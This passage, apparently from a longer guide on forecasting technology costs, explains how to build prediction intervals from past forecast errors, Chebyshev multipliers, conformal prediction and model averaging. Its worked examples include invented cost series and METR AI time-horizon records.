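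For example, in the ten-origin test on the invented series of 16 yearly costs, the random walk with a five-year window made ten one-year errors. From lowest to highest, in units of about 1 percent, they were −10.2, −5.4, −4, −3.6, −2, −0.8, 1, 6, 7 and 11. At the end of the series, the forecast for the next change is −9.8. *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited* (Lee and Scholtes, 2013) uses a quantile rule that selects the second-lowest and the highest of ten errors for an 80 percent interval. The limits are therefore −9.8 − 5.4 = −15.2 and −9.8 + 11 = 1.2.

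The random-walk formula gives an interval of −15.0 to −4.6. It estimates volatility from only the last five changes, which were fairly similar. The past errors also include the year when the model forecast a 9 percent fall and the cost rose by 2 percent, so the interval based on them has a much higher upper limit.

### When past errors beat a formula

Lee and Scholtes simulated series of 120 observations and made forecasts from windows of 30. They compared a standard formula with two methods based on past forecast errors. One assumes a normal distribution and uses the errors' average and standard deviation, and the other uses their quantiles. The table shows how often nominal 80 percent intervals contained the outcome ten steps ahead.

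| True process | Forecaster's model | Formula | Past errors, normal | Past errors, quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to a fixed average | Correct | 74% | 74% | 73% |
| Returns to a fixed average | Random walk | 92% | 77% | 76% |
| Random walk | Returns to a fixed average | 67% | 73% | 71% |

Using past errors to widen intervals offers no advantage when the model is correct. It helps when the forecaster has mistaken temporary shocks for permanent ones or the reverse, although coverage still falls short of 80 percent. This mistake is easy to make, since a unit-root test in the simulations failed to reject a random walk for about 70 percent of the series that returned to their average.

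Intervals built from past errors can also correct for a biased forecast. When Lee and Scholtes added a constant bias as large as the noise to every forecast, the formula's coverage one step ahead fell to 59 percent. The intervals from past errors still covered 78 to 79 percent of outcomes, because the past errors included the bias and shifted the intervals to offset it.

On nine monthly series of inflation-adjusted exchange rates, the two methods had similar coverage one month ahead. With a model in which rates return to an average, the formula's 80 percent intervals covered 76 to 83 percent of outcomes, and those from past errors covered 76 to 84 percent. At longer lead times, up to ten months, the formula's coverage depended heavily on the model and the country, while coverage from past errors was much steadier.

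The theory behind the method requires stationary data, so a forecaster should apply the method to changes in the logarithm of cost, not to cost. The theory also requires a training window of fixed length. With an expanding window, the early errors come from short records with poor parameter estimates, and they overstate the error of a forecast made from the full record.

The larger obstacle for technology forecasts is the amount of data the method needs. Lee and Scholtes found that it generally needs at least 120 observations for lead times of up to ten periods, which would mean 120 years of annual cost data. They also warn that the interval reflects average conditions over the record, not current ones.

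The method works with any source of central forecasts, including expert judgment. Kaack and colleagues (2017) and Shlyakhter and colleagues (1994) studied intervals based on past errors for energy projections. Those projections were not simple fitted trends, so the studies are only indirect evidence about intervals around a trend line.

### Gardner's wider multiplier

According to *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts* (Gardner, 1988), Williams and Goodman's procedure was so tedious that apparently nobody had used it since 1971. Gardner proposed fitting the model only once and measuring the standard deviation of its errors on the training data, separately for each lead time. The forecaster then multiplies each standard deviation by a number from Chebyshev's inequality.

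By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/k² of the probability in any distribution with a finite variance lies more than k standard deviations from the mean. For a 95 percent interval, 1/k² is 0.05, so k is 4.47, compared with the normal multiplier of 1.96. For a 90 percent interval, k is 3.16 instead of 1.645.

Gardner tested this on the M-competition series, using exponential smoothing for the central forecasts.

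| Series | Nominal coverage | Chebyshev multiplier | Normal multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of 111 | 95% | 95.8% | 79.1% |
| Sample of 111 | 90% | 90.8% | 72.9% |
| All 1,001 | 95% | 96.4% | 78.2% |
| The 17 in the sample with under 20 training observations | 95% | 82.7% | 57.3% |

The close match to 95 percent is partly a coincidence. Chebyshev's inequality gives a minimum coverage, so its intervals usually cover much more than their nominal share. If the later errors had been normally distributed, the 79.1 percent coverage of the normal intervals would mean that the later errors were about 1.56 times as large as the training errors. The Chebyshev intervals would have covered 99.6 percent of outcomes. They covered 95.8 percent because extreme errors were also more common than in a normal distribution.

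Together, the larger errors and the heavier tails roughly offset the extra width, but Gardner says there is no guarantee that they will on other data. He already knew from earlier studies that ordinary 95 percent intervals had covered only about 80 percent of outcomes on the same 111 series, so this was not a fresh test of whether intervals needed widening.

The last row of the table matters most for technology forecasts, because many cost records have fewer than 20 yearly values. About one outcome in six fell outside the 95 percent intervals from such short records, even with a multiplier more than twice the normal one.

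The intervals can also be too wide to be useful. Chatfield was referring to methods like Gardner's when he complained about very wide 95 percent intervals. For the 2013 solar forecast, the random-walk formula with independent shocks gives a standard error of 0.36 at five years. The 95 percent interval extends a factor of 2.0 above and below the forecast with the normal multiplier, and a factor of 5.0 with Chebyshev's. With Chebyshev's multiplier, the interval for 2018 would run from 10 cents to $2.49 per watt, for a module that cost 82 cents per watt in 2013.

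Chatfield also objects that standard deviations taken from training errors are unreliable for short series and long lead times, and may even shrink as the lead time grows. He suggests averaging them over neighbouring lead times.

### Limits from ranked errors

*Conformal prediction* uses a counting argument to choose which past error sets the interval's width. In the basic form, the forecaster sorts the errors by absolute size and uses one of them as the half-width.

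The argument assumes that the past errors and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to be the smallest, the largest or anywhere in between. With n past errors it has n + 1 possible ranks, so the probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest past error is

k / (n + 1)

if there are no ties. The forecaster picks the smallest k that makes this at least as large as the nominal coverage.

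With n past errors, even the largest one guarantees a coverage of only n/(n + 1), so three errors give 75 percent. An 80 percent interval therefore needs at least four past errors, and a 90 percent interval needs at least nine. With fewer, the method returns an infinite interval. Wang and Girolimetto (2026), in *conformalForecast*, express the same rule by giving each past error a weight of 1/(n + 1) and giving the remaining weight to an infinite error.

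A forecaster who wants separate upper and lower limits needs more past errors, because each limit can account for only half of the misses. With separate limits, an 80 percent interval needs nine errors and a 90 percent interval needs 19.

The ten errors from the invented cost series are enough for an 80 percent interval. Since 0.8 × 11 is 8.8, which rounds up to 9, the method uses the ninth-smallest absolute error, 10.2.

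| Method | 80 percent interval for the next change | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Random-walk formula | −15.0 to −4.6 | 10.5 |
| Quantiles of past errors | −15.2 to 1.2 | 16.4 |
| Conformal prediction | −20.0 to 0.4 | 20.4 |

The quantile interval also falls short of 80 percent coverage by the counting argument. Its limits come from the second-lowest and the highest of the ten signed errors, and a new exchangeable error would fall between them with probability 8/11, or 73 percent. The shortfall would be negligible with hundreds of past errors.

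Conformal coverage is an average over all the sets of past errors the forecaster might have had. Suppose a 90 percent interval uses the largest of nine independent errors. If all nine happened to be small, the interval will be too narrow. Its true coverage will be below 80 percent about 13 percent of the time, which is the probability (0.8⁹) that all nine errors fall within the central 80 percent of their distribution.

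### How trending data break the assumption

Raw technology data are not exchangeable, because when costs fall, the high values come early and the low ones late. Forecasting from the trend removes much of this pattern, but the errors can still depend on their order. If progress speeds up, the later errors will mostly have the same sign. Overlapping forecasts share shocks, so neighbouring errors resemble each other. Getting nine errors from five-year forecasts that don't overlap, each fitted to five yearly changes, would require 51 yearly costs.

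By 19 November 2025, the regression that refits to all earlier records in METR's time horizons had made five forecasts with known outcomes. All five outcomes were above the median forecast, by factors of about 1.3 to 2.0. For the next record, Claude Opus 4.5, the median forecast was 138 minutes. An 80 percent conformal interval, which uses the largest of the five errors, runs from about 70 to 270 minutes. METR's original estimate was 289 minutes, above the interval. With only five errors, a 90 percent interval would have been infinite.

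Some versions of the method give recent errors more weight. Wang and Girolimetto explain that this can reduce the influence of outdated errors but does not by itself guarantee coverage when the distribution changes. Weighting also reduces the effective number of past errors. If each error counts for 20 percent less than the one after it, all past errors together never have more than five times the weight of the latest one. The infinite error then has at least a sixth of the total weight, so a 90 percent interval stays infinite however long the record is.

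Adaptive versions widen the intervals after a miss and narrow them slightly after a hit. For forecasts one step ahead, this can bring the long-run share of misses to the intended level without assuming exchangeability. But 20 yearly observations of a technology are too few to rely on a long-run result. Wang and Girolimetto also note that the method can produce infinite or empty intervals.

*Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (Halkiewicz, 2026) replaces exchangeability with two weaker assumptions. The distribution of errors may change, but only slowly, and errors far apart in time must be nearly independent. The method estimates the interval width from only the most recent errors. Using more errors makes the estimate less noisy but brings in older ones that may no longer be relevant. In the main case, the best number of errors grows as the two-thirds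 power of the series length. Coverage is then only approximately correct and can be too high or too low, but the approximation improves as the series gets longer.

The tests used six series of economic, financial and electricity data with hundreds or thousands of observations. Coverage of nominal 90 percent intervals was within two percentage points of 90 at lead times of one and five steps. At 22 steps, average coverage fell to 87.1 percent, and coverage for unemployment was only 81 or 82 percent. Halkiewicz attributes this mainly to a wrong forecasting model and to errors whose distribution changed too quickly. Intervals based on recent errors had a better interval score than those based on the whole history of errors in 31 of 36 comparisons, and the median improvement in those 31 was 12.3 percent.

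There are two reasons to treat these results cautiously. First, the paper takes the best number of past errors to use from the lowest point on a curve of test scores, so it seems to have chosen and scored that number on the same outcomes. Second, at longer lead times, the algorithm as written includes errors from forecasts whose outcomes would not yet be known at the forecast origin. For example, the error of a five-year forecast made last year can't be calculated yet. If the tests followed the algorithm literally, the results at five and 22 steps used future data.

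The two-thirds rule is also little help for a short record. For 20 yearly observations, it gives about seven errors, multiplied by an unknown constant. Halkiewicz's method would still give a finite 90 percent interval from seven errors because it leaves out the infinite error. But that interval would cover only 7/8 of outcomes, or about 88 percent, even if the errors were exchangeable.

### Borrowing errors from other technologies

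A forecaster with six yearly costs and a training window of five changes has no past five-year errors, but can use the errors of other series. Makridakis and colleagues measured under-coverage and also published tables from the 1,001 M-competition series to help forecasters set more realistic intervals.

For technology costs, the natural source of past errors is Farmer and Lafond's test, in which squared errors were about twice as large as the formula for independent shocks predicted. Multiplying the interval's half-width on the log scale by √2 allows for this. In the earlier example of a $100 product with five yearly changes, this widens the 90 percent interval for five years ahead from between $22 and $167 to between $15 and $253.

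Conformal prediction can also use errors from other technologies. Given one normalized error from each of 53 technologies at the lead time of interest, the forecaster uses the 49th smallest in size as the multiplier for a 90 percent interval, because 0.9 × (53 + 1) = 48.6, which rounds up to 49. Exchangeability must then hold between technologies instead of between years, which in effect means that the new technology has to be like one drawn at random from the same group.

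That assumption often fails. Forecasters tend to study a technology because it has recently improved unusually fast, and Farmer and Lafond excluded technologies whose costs did not clearly fall. The past errors may also not include an event that affects every technology at once. For example, many of Farmer and Lafond's chemical records do not cover the 1973 oil crisis.

### Averaging over models and training windows

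Another option is to combine the forecasts of several plausible models. Chatfield notes that this usually makes central forecasts more accurate, but that there is no simple formula for the interval around a combined forecast. One solution is Bayesian model averaging, which gives each model a probability and averages the models' predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

For the invented device with 20 years of costs, the 90 percent interval at ten years extends by a factor of 1.30 around the median for the trend regression and 3.16 for the random walk. Suppose both models have the same median and the forecaster considers them equally likely. The combined 90 percent interval should leave out 10 percent of the total probability. Nearly all of that 10 percent comes from the random walk, because almost none of the regression's probability lies outside this interval. Since the random walk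 has half the total weight, the interval leaves out about 20 percent of the random walk's own probability. The combined interval is therefore approximately the random walk's 80 percent interval, with a factor of 2.4.

If the random walk is correct, this interval covers 80 percent of outcomes, and if the regression is correct, it covers nearly all of them. The 90 percent coverage is an average over the forecaster's uncertainty about which model is correct. Averaging the half-widths of the two intervals gives a factor of 2.0, which would cover only 70 percent of outcomes if the random walk is correct.

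The same calculation can combine forecasts from different training windows. In April 2025, the regression on all 11 of METR's records gave a 90 percent interval of 48 to 206 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and the regression on the latest six gave 129 to 669 minutes. Weighting the two forecasts equally would have given an interval of roughly one to nine hours, which includes the outcome of 4.8 hours. One success with weights chosen afterwards is not evidence of calibration, but it shows how averaging can help a forecaster who can't tell whether an acceleration is real.

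Averaging assumes that at least one candidate model is close to the truth and that the weights are reasonable. A short record contains little information about the weights, so they mostly reflect the forecaster's prior beliefs. The candidates can also all be wrong, as Draper's ten oil-price models were, and averaging them may not correct the error.

### Widening by judgment

The last option is to let the forecaster decide how much to widen the interval. This can account for things that past errors don't reflect, such as a planned change in a benchmark or a new trade restriction. It assumes the forecaster can judge how much those things will add to the error.

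Experts' cost ranges have often been too narrow, and Chatfield quotes a 1996 review that called the evidence on the accuracy and calibration of judgmental intervals "not very encouraging". Widening a calculated interval is easier than setting one from scratch, since the result can't be narrower than the formula's interval. But the forecaster has no data to show how much widening is enough, and could widen too little or make the range too wide to use.

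### Testing the correction on new outcomes

Any of these corrections can look successful when tested on the data used to choose it. In the ten-origin test, the random-walk formula's 80 percent intervals contained seven of the ten outcomes. Making every interval 20 percent wider would have captured the closest of the three misses, and a forecaster who did so could report coverage of exactly 80 percent on the same ten outcomes.

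A forecaster who widens the intervals just enough to cover eight of ten past outcomes has in effect sorted the ten errors by their size relative to the interval and used the eighth-smallest as the multiplier. The next outcome has less than an 80 percent chance of falling inside. If the relative errors are exchangeable, the chance that the next one is no larger than the multiplier is 8/11, or 73 percent. The conformal rule would use the ninth-smallest error, which requires intervals 63 percent wider and raises coverage to 9/11, or 82 percent.

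The rank rule allows this reuse only if the forecaster chooses the whole procedure in advance, not after comparing several windows, weights and models. A forecaster who wants to compare them can choose the correction at early origins and test it at later ones, leaving out any training forecast whose outcome comes after the test begins.

A forecaster with data on many technologies can choose the correction using some of them and test it on the rest. Related technologies, such as chemicals exposed to the same oil prices, should stay in the same group, or a shock common to both groups will make the correction look better than it is. A single short series has too few outcomes to split, so the forecaster has to take the multiplier from other technologies, record it with the forecast and wait for the result.
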